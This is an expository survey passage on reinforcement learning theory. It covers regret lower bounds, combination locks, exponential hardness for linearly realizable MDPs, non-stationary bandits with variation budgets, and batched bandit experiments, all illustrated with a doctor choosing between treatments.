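Here M̄ is the agent's current guess about the environment, and p is the probability distribution from which it draws its next decision π. M is the worst environment in the model class for that p. D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which, like the KL divergence, measures how easily the resulting data would distinguish M from the guess. γ is how much regret the agent will accept per unit of information. The full coefficient uses the guess that gives this expression its highest value.

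The doctor knows that treatment A cures 60% of patients and guesses that B cures 50%, though it might cure 70%. She gives B with probability p. If her guess is right, she loses 0.1p cures per patient and learns nothing new. If B cures 70%, she loses 0.1(1 − p) cures per patient, but the information she gains offsets this loss by 0.042γp, where γ is the weight she gives information relative to cures lost. When γ is 100, the larger of the two net losses is smallest at p = 2.3%, where it is 0.0023 cures per patient. When γ is 10, she values information less, and the best p rises to 16%.

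For a bandit with K arms, the coefficient is proportional to K/γ. Over T steps, total regret is about TK/γ that is not offset by the information the agent gains, plus about γ for gaining that information. These two terms are equal when γ is √(KT), which gives the square-root bound again.

Foster and colleagues proved that the coefficient sets a lower bound on regret for any model class, and gave an algorithm whose regret comes close to it. The algorithm estimates the environment from all the data so far and draws its next decision from the distribution p that solves the problem above. Its regret matches the lower bound up to a factor that depends on how hard the environment is to estimate. For linear bandits, for example, the coefficient gives a lower bound of only √(dT), while the true rate is d√T. The theory assumes that the model class contains the true environment.

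### From the hardest environment to a typical one

Garivier and colleagues distinguish theorems about some "well-chosen" difficult problem from theorems about all problems. The worst-case bounds here are of the first kind. They prove that a hard environment exists, but don't measure how often an agent would meet one.

In the hardest bandits, each mistake reduces the reward only slightly. An agent that never finds the best of the ten arms loses 0.08 percentage points per step, and the worst-case regret per step shrinks towards zero as T grows. High total regret can therefore come from many trivial losses.

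Real environments may also have structure that the general bound doesn't account for. *Reinforcement Learning in a Birth and Death Process* (2023) studies systems such as queues, whose state moves up or down one step at a time. In these systems, regret need not grow with the number of states.

Regret can also grow more slowly when the gaps between the best action and the others stay fixed as the number of episodes increases. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Zhang, Zheng and Xue, 2026) studies MDPs in which d features determine the transition probabilities. The worst-case regret over T episodes of H steps each is of order d√(H³T). If every suboptimal action is worse by at least Δ, an algorithm that nearly achieves this rate also has regret of at most about d²H³/Δ + d⁶H⁵, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations,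 its regret grew roughly logarithmically, but the proven bound takes much longer to improve on the worst-case one. When d and H are both 10, the d⁶H⁵ term alone exceeds the worst-case bound until about 10¹⁷ episodes have passed, ignoring constants and logarithms.

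## Long chains of correct actions and exponential lower bounds

The bounds for episodic MDPs grow only moderately with the length of an episode. They assume that the agent observes every state it passes through and that there are few enough states to visit each one many times. Without these conditions, the regret from exploration can grow exponentially with the number of correct actions the agent must take in a row.

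### The combination lock

The standard example is the combination lock, which *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* traces back to Koenig and Simmons. In each episode the agent takes H actions, each chosen from A options, and gets a reward of 1 only if all H match a secret code. With 20 steps and four actions there are 4²⁰ possible codes, or about 1.1 × 10¹². An agent that acts at random therefore plays about a trillion episodes, on average, before its first reward.

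Now suppose that a correct action leads to a new state, a wrong one leads to a dead end for the rest of the episode, and the agent can tell the two apart. It can then work out the code one step at a time by repeating the part it knows and trying a new action at the next step. At most three actions can fail at each of the 20 steps, so the agent opens the lock after at most 60 failed episodes.

If the agent sees nothing until the end, the best it can do is try the codes without repeating any. This takes about 550 billion episodes on average when all codes are equally likely. Even with perfect memory and reasoning, the agent still needs half as many episodes as random play. It would need only a tiny fraction as many if it could see the intermediate states.

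An agent can also fail to use what it sees. Q-learning keeps an estimate of future reward for each action in each state and updates it after every step. If all the estimates start at zero and the agent explores at random, they stay at zero until the agent happens to enter the right code. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that optimistic strategies, which favor actions whose value is still uncertain, avoid this. Their regret is polynomial in H and the numbers of states and actions.

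*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) compares how many samples an agent needs on a chain of states under different rewards. With 20 states on each side of the starting point, an agent that learns only from the environment's own reward needs at least about a million samples on average. An exploration bonus reduces this to 840, and adding rewards for steps in the right direction reduces it to 42.

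Intermediate rewards can also mislead an agent. *PC-PG* (2020) tests agents on a pair of locks with ten actions per step, where each correct action gives a reward of −1/H and each wrong one gives 0. An agent that follows the immediate rewards learns to leave the correct path right away.

### How much the final reward reveals

*Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (Zhuo, Gupta and Nagarajan, 2026) studies agents that see only the total reward of each episode, not the states they visited. With A actions and H steps per episode, regret over T episodes is at least of order A^(H/2) · √T, even with two states at each step. For four actions and 20 steps, A^(H/2) is about a million, so regret can grow in proportion to T for about a trillion episodes. If the agent also sees the states it visits, an earlier algorithm by Efroni and colleagues has regret of order HSA√T, where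 S is the number of states at each step. In the same example, with two states at each step, HSA is only 160.

So a late reward doesn't by itself make learning slow. When the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step, every episode gives the agent one equation about those rewards, and the agent can combine equations from many episodes.

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies episodes divided into m segments, with feedback to the agent after each one. If the feedback is the sum of the segment's rewards plus noise, the number of segments hardly affects regret. If the feedback is only yes or no, and the probability of a yes rises with that sum along an S-shaped curve, regret has an unavoidable factor of exp(H · r/(2m)) · √m, where H is the number of steps in an episode and r is the highest reward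 per step. With 20 steps and r equal to 1, this factor is about 22,000 for one segment and 24 for four. The curve is almost flat when the sum is large, so a good long segment and a slightly better one both nearly always get a yes.

The number of episodes needed can be exponential even when episodes are very short. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) constructed two-step problems with known transitions in which d numbers determine the rewards. To come within ε of the optimum, an agent needs about d²/ε² episodes if it sees the reward of each step, but a number exponential in d if it sees only the total. They also proved that the two kinds of feedback are equally good, up to a factor of about H, if a single mixture of situations represents reasonably well everything that any policy can encounter.

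Training a language model with a reward only for a correct final answer resembles opening a lock, because partial progress goes unrewarded. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) derives that standard training algorithms need exponentially fewer samples when correct opening steps are also rewarded. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may never receive a learning signal if it starts with a near-zero probability of producing the target, so the amount of exploration needed depends heavily on what the model could already do.

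### Large worlds and linear values

If the states are images or texts, there are far too many for an agent to visit them all. Li (2025) notes in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that an agent may be very unlikely to meet the same state twice. It therefore has to apply what it learns in one state to others, which researchers call function approximation.

The simplest version assumes that values are linear. The optimal action value Q*(s, a) is the reward that the agent can expect for the rest of the episode if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. These values are linearly realizable if, at every step h,

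Q*ₕ(s, a) = φ(s, a) · θₕ

Here φ(s, a) is a list of d features that the agent can compute, and θₕ is a list of d unknown weights. In chess, the features might describe the pieces left on the board after a move. An agent that knew the weights could calculate the value of every action and choose the best one.

When episodes last a single step, this is the linear bandit, where regret grows with the number of features and barely with the number of actions. Longer episodes are harder because Q* is defined by optimal play after action a, and the agent doesn't yet know how to play optimally. The reward it collects therefore also reflects its later mistakes.

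Linear realizability is not enough for efficient learning, although researchers long hoped it would be. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved this in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*. In the worst case, an agent needs at least min(e^Ω(d), Ω(2^H)) samples, where Ω stands for "at least a constant times". This number is exponential in the number of features d or the number of steps H, whichever gives less. The bound holds even if the agent has a simulator that it can set to any state.

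The hard MDPs have deterministic transitions, and only the reward at the final step is random. One action in each state is better than all the others, but by the final step its advantage is exponentially small, and the noise in the reward hides it. The problem would be easy if that reward were deterministic too, because an algorithm by Wen and Van Roy would then make at most d suboptimal choices, however many episodes it played. Each episode that contradicts the agent's estimate provides a new exact equation for the weights, and d independent equations determine them.

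### The leaking complete graph

*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) proves that an exponential lower bound holds for online learning even if the best action in every state beats the next best by a fixed gap. Online here means that the agent must play each episode from the start.

The hard environment is called a "leaking complete graph". It uses m unit vectors in d-dimensional space. At most d vectors can be exactly perpendicular to each other, but there can be exp(d/288) of them if their pairwise inner products only have to lie between −1/6 and 1/6. Each vector v(a) corresponds to one action and one state, both labeled a. One action, a*, is the best, but the learner doesn't know which.

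Let s(a, b) = ⟨v(a), v(b)⟩ + 1/3. When v(a) and v(b) are different directions, s(a, b) lies between 1/6 and 1/2. At every step except the last, the following rules apply in state a.

| Action in state a | Reward | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The secret action a* | s(a, a*) | The episode is over |
| Any other action b | −s(a, b)/3 | The agent moves to state b with probability s(a, b); otherwise the episode is over |
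| The action a itself | 1/8 | The episode is over |

At the last step, the reward of each action is simply its optimal value.

The values are linear because of the small penalty for ordinary actions. Action b costs s(a, b)/3, but with probability s(a, b) it brings the agent to state b, where the secret action is worth v(b) · v(a*) + 1/3. The penalty exactly cancels the contribution of the 1/3, which leaves

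Q*(a, b) = s(a, b) · v(b) · v(a*)

The agent can calculate s(a, b) and v(b), so only the weights v(a*) are unknown. Ordinary actions are worth at most 1/12, repeating the state's own action is worth 1/8, and the secret action is worth at least 1/6. The gap is therefore at least 1/24. In state a*, the state's own action is best, by the same margin.

Before the last step, the rewards and transitions of ordinary actions are the same whichever action is the secret one, a*. The agent can learn about a* only by choosing it or by surviving to the last step. It survives each step with probability at most 1/2, so it reaches the end of a 100-step episode with probability at most 2⁻⁹⁹, and it tries no more than two actions per episode on average. With 10,000 features there are about 10¹⁵ actions. The agent therefore needs about 3 × 10¹⁴ episodes for an even chance of trying a*, and it loses at least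 1/24 in expected reward in nearly every unsuccessful episode.

Wang and colleagues proved that an agent needs at least 2^(c · min(d, H)) samples to find a policy within 0.05 of the optimum, even if it only has to succeed slightly more than 10% of the time. Here d is the number of features, H is the episode length, and c is a positive constant. The bound depends on the smaller of d and H because the agent would often reach the last step if episodes were short, and would have few actions to try if d were small. The constant is small, and with 1,000 features, exp(d/288) is only about 32.

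### Fewer actions

This environment is hard because it has exponentially many actions and an ordinary action gives no information about the weights except that it isn't the secret one. The agent therefore has to rule out actions one by one, which would take few steps if there were few actions. The number of actions alone would not make the problem hard, since in a linear bandit with equally many actions, each pull improves the estimate for all of them.

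Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021), in *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, showed that planning can be hard even when the agent has only a few actions to choose from, if it must find a secret sequence of choices. In their construction, the secret is a string of p plus and minus signs. The agent builds each guess through many small decisions, so it can produce 2^p different strings with only a few actions per step. Each new guess must differ from the last in at least a quarter of its signs, and the reward the agent can still obtain shrinks with each wrong guess. If no guess is close to the secret, the agent gets a reward of 1 with exponentially small probability and 0 otherwise.

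The number of samples is then exponential in min(d^(1/4), H^(1/2)), and the number of actions only needs to be about as large as that minimum. With 10,000 features and 100 steps, both expressions equal 10, so about ten actions per step would be enough, compared with 10¹⁵ for the leaking graph, although the exponent is also far smaller. As in the 2020 result, the number of samples remains exponential even with unrestricted use of a simulator.

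Weisz and colleagues gave a planning algorithm for a fixed number of actions A. Its number of simulator queries is polynomial in (dH/δ)^A, where δ is the loss in reward that the agent will accept. The algorithm works for linearly realizable action values if the transitions are deterministic. Weisz and colleagues left open whether random transitions make the problem hard again.

### A simulator that can start anywhere

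If the action values are linear and there is a constant gap, an agent that can set its simulator to any state needs only polynomially many samples. It can work backwards from the last step, where the reward is a sample of the action value. It estimates the weights from these samples, and because of the gap, a sufficiently accurate estimate identifies the best action in every state. The agent can then act optimally at the last step, which lets it sample optimal action values at the step before, and it repeats this process back to the first step.

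In the leaking graph, the simulator lets the agent start at the last step without having to survive until then. Rewards at that step contain no noise, so with 10,000 features the agent can learn the weights from at most 10,001 well-chosen queries. An agent that always starts at the beginning needs hundreds of trillions of episodes to learn them.

This difference depends on the large number of states. Wang and colleagues point out that the known bounds with and without a simulator are nearly the same when the agent can visit every state many times. They also modified their environment so that some policy reaches every state with certainty, and learning remained exponentially hard. Such a policy uses the secret action, so the agent can't follow it without already knowing that action.

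A chess program can set up any position, but some simulators can return only to states that the agent has already reached, as in a computer game with saved positions. Weisz and colleagues identified problems in which this restriction alone raises the number of queries needed from polynomial to exponential, because the agent no longer knows which states are reachable. Outside software, even returning to an earlier state is often impossible. A doctor, for example, can't return a patient to the state before a treatment.

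### Assumptions that make learning feasible

Several stronger assumptions make polynomial learning possible even without a simulator. In a linear MDP, the transition probabilities and rewards, as well as the optimal values, are linear in the features. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this "the cleanest structured setting". This linearity makes the action values of every policy linear too, so data from the agent's own imperfect play are still useful.

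Linear Bellman completeness is a weaker condition. To estimate values at step h from estimates at step h + 1, the agent takes each state and action and adds the expected immediate reward to the highest estimated value in the next state, averaged over where the action may lead. Completeness means that the result is linear in the features whenever the estimate at step h + 1 is, so the agent can carry linear estimates back from the end of the episode one step at a time. If the result isn't linear, the agent has to approximate it at each step, and these errors accumulate over the episode. According to *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026), all linear MDPs satisfy the condition, and so does the linear quadratic regulator, a standard model in control engineering.

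Low Bellman rank covers a wider range of problems, including some with nonlinear values. The Bellman error of a candidate value function is the difference between the value it assigns now and the immediate reward plus the value it assigns next. The Bellman rank is the rank of the matrix of average errors at step h, which has a row for each policy that might bring the agent to that step and a column for each candidate. If the rank is low, the errors under a few well-chosen policies determine the errors under all the others, so the agent doesn't need to try every policy to reject a wrong candidate. *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) lists 14 models and conditions from research of this kind, including the decision-estimation coefficient.

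Another condition, which Wang and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Du and colleagues, limits how much a policy's losses vary between states. If a mediocre policy loses a similar amount in most of the states it reaches, the agent will notice the loss in ordinary data. In the leaking graph, large errors can go unnoticed because they occur in late states that the agent almost never reaches. Together with linear values and a constant gap, this condition makes polynomial learning possible regardless of the number of actions.

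Determinism is the easiest of these assumptions to check. Ke, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Frozen Policy Iteration*, observe that in common test environments, such as balancing a pole or controlling simulated robots, most of the randomness comes from the starting position. Atari games are also deterministic after the reset, unless the experimenter makes actions repeat at random. Medicine and most physical experiments are not deterministic in this way. For deterministic transitions with random rewards and starting states, Ke and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm with regret of order √(d²H⁶T), assuming that the action values of every policy are linear.

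Completeness is harder to rely on. Ke and colleagues stress that adding features to a model can destroy completeness, even though the larger model can represent everything the smaller one could. This is a problem for neural networks with billions of parameters, where selecting exactly the right features may be impossible. Adding features preserves linear realizability, since the agent can give an unnecessary feature a weight of zero, but linear realizability guarantees much less than completeness.

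Some tasks are easy enough that an agent doesn't need to explore carefully. *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient* (2018) describes properties of MDPs that make random exploration sufficient, and relates them to common test environments to partly explain why simple methods had worked there. The exponential bounds come from environments designed to give no partial credit. They show that efficient learning can't be guaranteed in every large environment with linear values, but they don't show how many practical tasks are like this.

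### Samples and computation

All the lower bounds above are on the number of samples, so they apply even to an agent with unlimited computing power. When a problem needs few samples, computing a good policy from them can still take a very long time.

Kane and colleagues proved this for MDPs with three actions, deterministic transitions and random rewards, in which the optimal values of both states and actions are linear. Polynomially many samples are enough, but the computing time must be exponential in roughly min(d^(1/4), H^(1/4)) if a standard conjecture about 3-SAT is true. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions. Each state in their MDP represents an assignment, and the agent's actions change the values of its variables. An agent that quickly found a policy with high reward could therefore also solve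 3-SAT quickly, which the conjecture rules out. Without noise in the rewards, time proportional to dH would be enough.

Better algorithms can sometimes remove a computational obstacle. Researchers knew for years that polynomially many samples suffice under linear Bellman completeness, but the known methods required solving intractable optimization problems. *Linear Bellman Completeness Suffices for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Few Actions* (2024) gives an efficient algorithm when the number of actions is small. For deterministic transitions, Mhammedi and colleagues later found one that also handles large sets of actions, if the agent can quickly find the action with the highest estimated value in a given state. It needs only polynomially many samples and calculations in the horizon and the number of features.

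## Environments that change while the agent learns

In nearly all the problems so far, whatever the doctor learned about a treatment stayed true. But bacteria become resistant, and a drug that cured 60% of patients last year may cure only 40% this year. When the environment changes like this, an agent has to find the best action and then keep checking that it is still the best.

### Dynamic regret and two measures of change

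Suppose treatment A cures 60% of the first half million patients and 40% of the next half million, while B does the reverse. Each treatment cures half of all patients, so a doctor who always prescribes A has no regret compared with the best fixed treatment. A doctor who switched at the right moment would cure 100,000 more people. Dynamic regret includes this loss, because it compares the agent with the best action at each moment:

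R(T) = Σₜ (maxₐ μₜ(a) − E[μₜ(aₜ)])

Here μₜ(a) is the mean reward of arm a at step t, and aₜ is the arm that the agent pulls.

No strategy can do well if the best arm changes at random at every step, so researchers limit the amount of change in one of two ways. They either count the stretches L during which all mean rewards stay constant, or add up the sizes of the changes to get the total variation:

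V = Σₜ maxₐ |μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a)|

If B's cure rate jumps from 50% to 70% overnight, L is 2 and V is 0.2. If it climbs evenly over 1,000 patients, V is still 0.2, but L is about 1,000. An upper limit on V is called a variation budget.

### The block argument

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) proved a lower bound on regret for a given V in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*. Their proof repeats the hard bandit from the stationary worst-case bound many times in a row.

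The run of T steps is split into blocks of ℓ steps. In each block, one arm drawn at random has a success rate of 1/2 + ε, and all the others have 1/2. The draws are independent, so nothing the agent learned in earlier blocks helps it find the current best arm.

Within a block, the agent therefore faces the stationary problem with a horizon of ℓ, where the hardest ε is about √(K/ℓ) and the unavoidable regret is about √(Kℓ). There are T/ℓ blocks, so the total regret is about

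(T/ℓ) · √(Kℓ) = T · √(K/ℓ)

Shorter blocks mean more regret, but they also use up more variation. Each new block can change the mean rewards by ε, which adds up to about (T/ℓ) · √(K/ℓ) over the run. Setting this equal to V gives the shortest block that the budget allows, ℓ = K^(1/3) · (T/V)^(2/3), and the regret is then of order

(KV)^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

The table gives the orders of magnitude, without constants, for two arms and a million steps.

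| Total variation V | Block length | Gap in each block | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed world) | 1,000,000 | 0.0014 | 1,400 |
| 1 | 12,600 | 0.013 | 12,600 |
| 8 | 3,150 | 0.025 | 25,200 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 0.13 | 126,000 |

When V is 1, the environment changes about 80 times, by just over one percentage point each time, and the unavoidable regret is nine times as high as in a fixed environment.

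An agent that knows V can nearly achieve this rate by discarding all its data at regular intervals. Besbes and colleagues restarted a standard bandit algorithm after every block of about the length above, and proved that the restarted algorithm's regret matches the lower bound up to a factor that grows very slowly with the number of arms. In simulations with two arms and V = 3, its regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the predicted T^(2/3).

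The same argument works with the other measure of change. With L blocks of equal length, each block adds √(KT/L) to the regret, for a total of √(KLT). A single change in a run of a million steps therefore raises the worst-case rate for two arms only from about 1,400 to 2,000. Besbes and colleagues point out that the hard cases for a given V spread it over many small changes.

### Neglected arms that improve

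The block argument uses gaps so small that the agent can hardly detect them. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, showed that change can also force high regret when the gaps are large. They proved that if a strategy has regret R₀ in some fixed world, and a worse arm becomes the best one for part of the run, the strategy's regret can be at least of order T/R₀. A strategy with logarithmic regret in the fixed world can therefore have regret of about T/ln T in the changing one. To keep both regrets low, the agent has to accept regret of order √T in each.

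In the doctor's example, A cures 60% of patients and B cures 50%, so the Lai–Robbins bound allows her to give B to as few as 677 of a million patients. If we divide the million into 100 stretches of 10,000, there is at least one stretch in which she gives B to no more than seven patients on average. If B's cure rate rises to 70% during that stretch only, those seven patients provide evidence worth odds of less than 2 to 1. By Pinsker's inequality, she still gives A to at least 45% of the patients in the stretch and loses at least 450 cures.

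This problem remains even when rewards have no noise, so that a single pull reveals an arm's current value. Zhang (2026) studied this case in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and the other gives 0.4 but may rise to 0.6 at an unknown time. If the agent checks the second arm 100 times in a million steps, it loses 10 in reward when nothing changes. If the arm does improve, the agent may miss the change for about 10,000 steps and lose another 1,000. With 1,000 checks, each of these losses is about 100. Zhang proved that no strategy can improve on this tradeoff by more than a constant factor, even if the agent knows the possible reward values in advance.

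### Old evidence

A decline in the arm the agent is using is easier to notice, because it appears in the agent's data. But old data can hide it. Suppose A has cured 60% of 500,000 patients and its cure rate then falls to 40%. A doctor who compares overall averages would have to treat another 500,000 patients with A before its average fell to B's 50%.

Mendelson and Tadmor (2025) proved in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* that one change is enough to make the regret of several standard strategies proportional to T. Explore-then-commit can lose nearly all the reward available after its trial period. The ε-greedy rule, which pulls a random arm with a fixed probability and otherwise the arm with the best average, has a worst-case regret of at least T/8 whatever that probability is. More exploration speeds up the discovery of a change, but it increases regret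 before the change. It also gathers more data about the arm that will improve, and the change makes that data outdated.

In a simulation by Garivier and Moulines, an arm's success rate rose from 40% to 90% at step 3,000 and fell back to 40% at step 5,000. UCB1 responded to the rise quickly because it had little data on that arm, so its estimate was still uncertain. After the fall, it took a very long time to return to the arm that was now best.

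The usual remedy is to give old data less weight. An agent can restart at fixed intervals, use only a sliding window of recent observations, or discount each observation as it ages. Wei and Srivastava (2021), in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits*, showed that all three methods achieve the optimal order of regret for a given V. Forgetting also adds regret, because the agent must keep relearning things that are still true. Mendelson and Tadmor proved that even if the world changes at most once, the standard sliding-window version of UCB has worst-case regret of at least order T^(2/3), whatever the window length. Other algorithms have regret of about √T in the same setting.

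### Change that never stops

As in a fixed world, the worst-case regret per step still shrinks towards zero if V grows more slowly than T. If V grows in proportion to T, the best block length no longer depends on T, and the regret per step stays at about

(K · V/T)^(1/3)

If the environment keeps changing, the learner never stops losing reward to exploration. For two treatments whose cure rates may change by a total of 100 percentage points per million patients, the loss is about 1.3 cures per 100 patients, leaving out constants, and it is as high for the billionth patient as for the first. If the cure rates change eight times as fast, the loss doubles.

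This bound applies to the hardest pattern of change, but Besbes and colleagues note that steady random drift has a similar effect. Slivkins and Upfal had earlier studied mean rewards that follow a random walk, and found that regret was also proportional to T. Garivier and Moulines considered abrupt changes that occur at a small rate r per step, with clear gaps between the arms. For a sliding window of suitable length, their upper bound on regret is of order T · √(r · ln(1/r)), so the bound on regret per step falls as changes become rarer but does not disappear.

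### Changing states and transitions

In an MDP, both the rewards and the results of actions can change. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses separate variation budgets for rewards and transition probabilities. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use changing websites, combines the two budgets after multiplying the transition budget by the episode length H, because a wrong step can affect every later reward in the episode. In a 20-step task, a change in the transitions counts 20 times as much as an equal change in the rewards.

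The block argument carries over too. *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL* (2020) proves that in a changing MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D, regret over T steps is at least of order

(SAV)^(1/3) · D^(2/3) · T^(2/3)

For resetting environments, H replaces D. With 100 states, ten actions, a diameter of 50 and a billion steps, the fixed-world rate √(DSAT) is about 7 million, ignoring constants. With V = 1, the rate rises to about 136 million. The diameter has a larger exponent than in a fixed world because a small change in the transition probabilities can keep the agent in poor states for a long time, so the same variation budget allows larger losses. If V grows in proportion to T, regret does too, and *Optimistic Policy Optimization is Provably Efficient in Non-stationary MDPs* (2021) calls such an environment "unlearnable".

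### Not knowing how fast the world changes

An agent that knows V can use it to set its block length, but in practice agents rarely know V. *Achieving Optimal Dynamic Regret for Non-stationary Bandits without Prior Information* (Auer, Chen and colleagues, 2019) presents algorithms that achieve the optimal worst-case rates, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing L or V.

One of them, AdSwitch, schedules extra checks of arms that look worse. Confirming a change of size s takes a number of pulls proportional to 1/s², so large changes take fewer pulls to detect, and AdSwitch checks for them more often. It ignores changes too small to close the arm's gap. If B is 10 percentage points worse than A, for example, the doctor doesn't need to know whether B has improved by two points. When AdSwitch detects a significant change, it restarts.

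*Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) extended this to MDPs with a method called MASTER. It schedules many copies of an ordinary learning algorithm for different lengths of time and always follows the active copy with the shortest schedule. Short runs can reveal large changes quickly, and longer runs can reveal smaller ones. Ignoring other factors, regret for bandits and episodic MDPs is at most of order √(LT) or V^(1/3) · T^(2/3) + √T, whichever is lower. If the environment never resets, MASTER achieves the lower of the two rates only if the agent knows the largest possible diameter, or both L and V.

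These guarantees may matter only for extremely long runs. In *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, Gerogiannis (2024) proved that MASTER's test for change never triggers at practical horizons, so MASTER behaves much like an algorithm that restarts at random. Its regret bound also stays above the maximum possible regret until T is unreasonably large. In simulated bandits with abrupt changes, methods that used a standard statistical test for change consistently did better than MASTER.

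Not knowing V increases regret even for an ideal algorithm. In a noise-free world that the agent knows to be fixed, it can try each arm once and then stop exploring. Without this knowledge, it has to keep checking for changes. Zhang proved that for any strategy that doesn't know V, there is a noise-free world in which its regret exceeds the best rate for a known V by a factor of at least order (T/K)^(1/4).

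### Predictable and announced changes

These lower bounds may seem too pessimistic because many changes are regular or announced in advance. Hospitals expect influenza in winter, and a company usually knows when it will redesign its website.

Knowing only when the changes happen does not lower the worst-case bound for a given V. In the block argument, the agent could know when every block starts and how large the gap is, and it would still lose as much, because it doesn't know which arm is now best. Knowing the dates does help when the gaps are large, since the agent can stop checking for changes between them. Suppose the doctor treats a million patients in ten stretches of equal length, and in each stretch one treatment cures 60% and the other 50%. If she knows when each stretch begins, she can start a new bandit problem each time. By the Lai–Robbins formula, she then loses about 56 cures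 per stretch, or 560 in total.

Regular patterns help more, because the agent can reuse what it has learned. If cure rates depend only on the season, the doctor faces four fixed bandit problems, and her data from last winter are still valid this winter. If the gap is the same in every season, the formula gives a regret of about 240 cures. This works only if nothing else changes the cure rates.

In a restless bandit, the agent knows the random process by which the arms change, but not their current condition. It has to pull an arm to see that arm's condition, and calculating the best policy is notoriously hard.

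A known limit on the total change can rule out some arms permanently. If no mean reward can change by more than V in total, an arm that starts more than 2V behind the best one can never overtake it. For ten noise-free arms and a million steps, Zhang's formula gives a regret of about 40 when V is 0.01 and about 3,200 when V is 1, ignoring constant factors.

Many changes also don't affect which arm is best. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2022) argues that such changes should hardly affect a good algorithm, although both L and V count them. In *Tracking Most Significant Arm Switches in Bandits*, Suk and Kpotufe (2021) gave an algorithm whose regret depends only on severe changes, where the best arm changes and staying with the old one would add a lot of regret over time. The algorithm doesn't need to be given the number of severe changes in advance.

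Structure across actions also helps when the environment changes. For linear bandits, *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity* (2018) proves a lower bound of order d^(2/3) · V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where V measures the change in the d unknown weights. For the doctor who combines 20 drugs, d^(2/3) is about 7, while treating each combination as a separate action would give a factor of K^(1/3), or about 100.

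If the agent sees the reward of every arm, as an investor does with stocks, it no longer has to give up reward to check neglected arms. It still has to decide how much old data to use, because a small recent change looks much like noise.

An agent can also settle for an arm that is good enough. *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization* (2026) describes earlier work on agents that count a loss only when the mean reward of the arm they choose is below a fixed threshold. If the arms' mean rewards don't change and at least one meets the threshold, the total regret of these agents can stay below a constant however long they run. A doctor who is satisfied with any cure rate above 55% can stay with A while it cures 60%, even if B becomes better. If A's cure rate falls to 50%, she has to start searching again.

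## Delayed results, batches and the limits of running experiments in parallel

So far, the doctor has seen how each patient did before treating the next one. Suppose instead that a treatment counts as a success only if the patient is healthy a year later. If she waited for each result before treating the next patient, 1,000 patients would take 1,000 years. She could treat many patients at once, and many doctors, or many copies of an artificial agent, could share the work. This allows more trials per year, but the results of one trial can't guide the choice of treatment in another that starts at the same time.

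The time needed therefore depends on the number of rounds as well as the number of trials. A round is a group of trials that all begin before the agent has seen any of their results. Running trials in parallel can reduce the number of rounds, but not the number of trials that the earlier bounds require.

### How many batches are enough

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues studied this question with clinical trials in mind in *Batched bandit problems* (2015). The agent divides its T steps into M batches and sees each batch's results only when that batch ends. Their strategy for two arms pulls both equally often until a statistical test favors one, then stays with that arm. If the test has favored neither arm before the last batch, the strategy picks the one with the higher average, because results from that batch arrive too late to use.

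With two batches, the learner can only explore-then-commit, with a trial whose length is fixed in advance. The worst-case regret is of order T^(2/3), because no single trial length suits both large and small gaps between the arms' mean rewards.

A third batch helps because the first can then be short and catch only large gaps, while the second looks for smaller ones. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, proved that with K arms and M batches, the best possible worst-case regret is, up to logarithmic factors,

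√K · T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

The table gives the value of the power of T at T = 1,000,000 steps, leaving out √K and constants. The last column shows when the agent should look at the results.

| Batches | Exponent of T | Power of T | Steps completed at each review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 | 2,700; 139,000 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000 |
| One per step | 1/2 | 1,000 | Every step |

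With four batches, the doctor looks at results only three times, and the worst-case rate is 1.6 times what it would be if she saw every result immediately. About log log T batches are enough to achieve the square-root rate, so going from a million steps to a trillion adds only one batch.

The batches must have very different sizes, though. If the doctor split a million patients into three equal batches and one treatment were better by 50 percentage points, the first batch alone would lose about 83,000 cures. Gao and colleagues also found that choosing the size of each batch after seeing the earlier results can improve the rate by at most a factor of M², which is logarithmic in T for the numbers of batches that matter.

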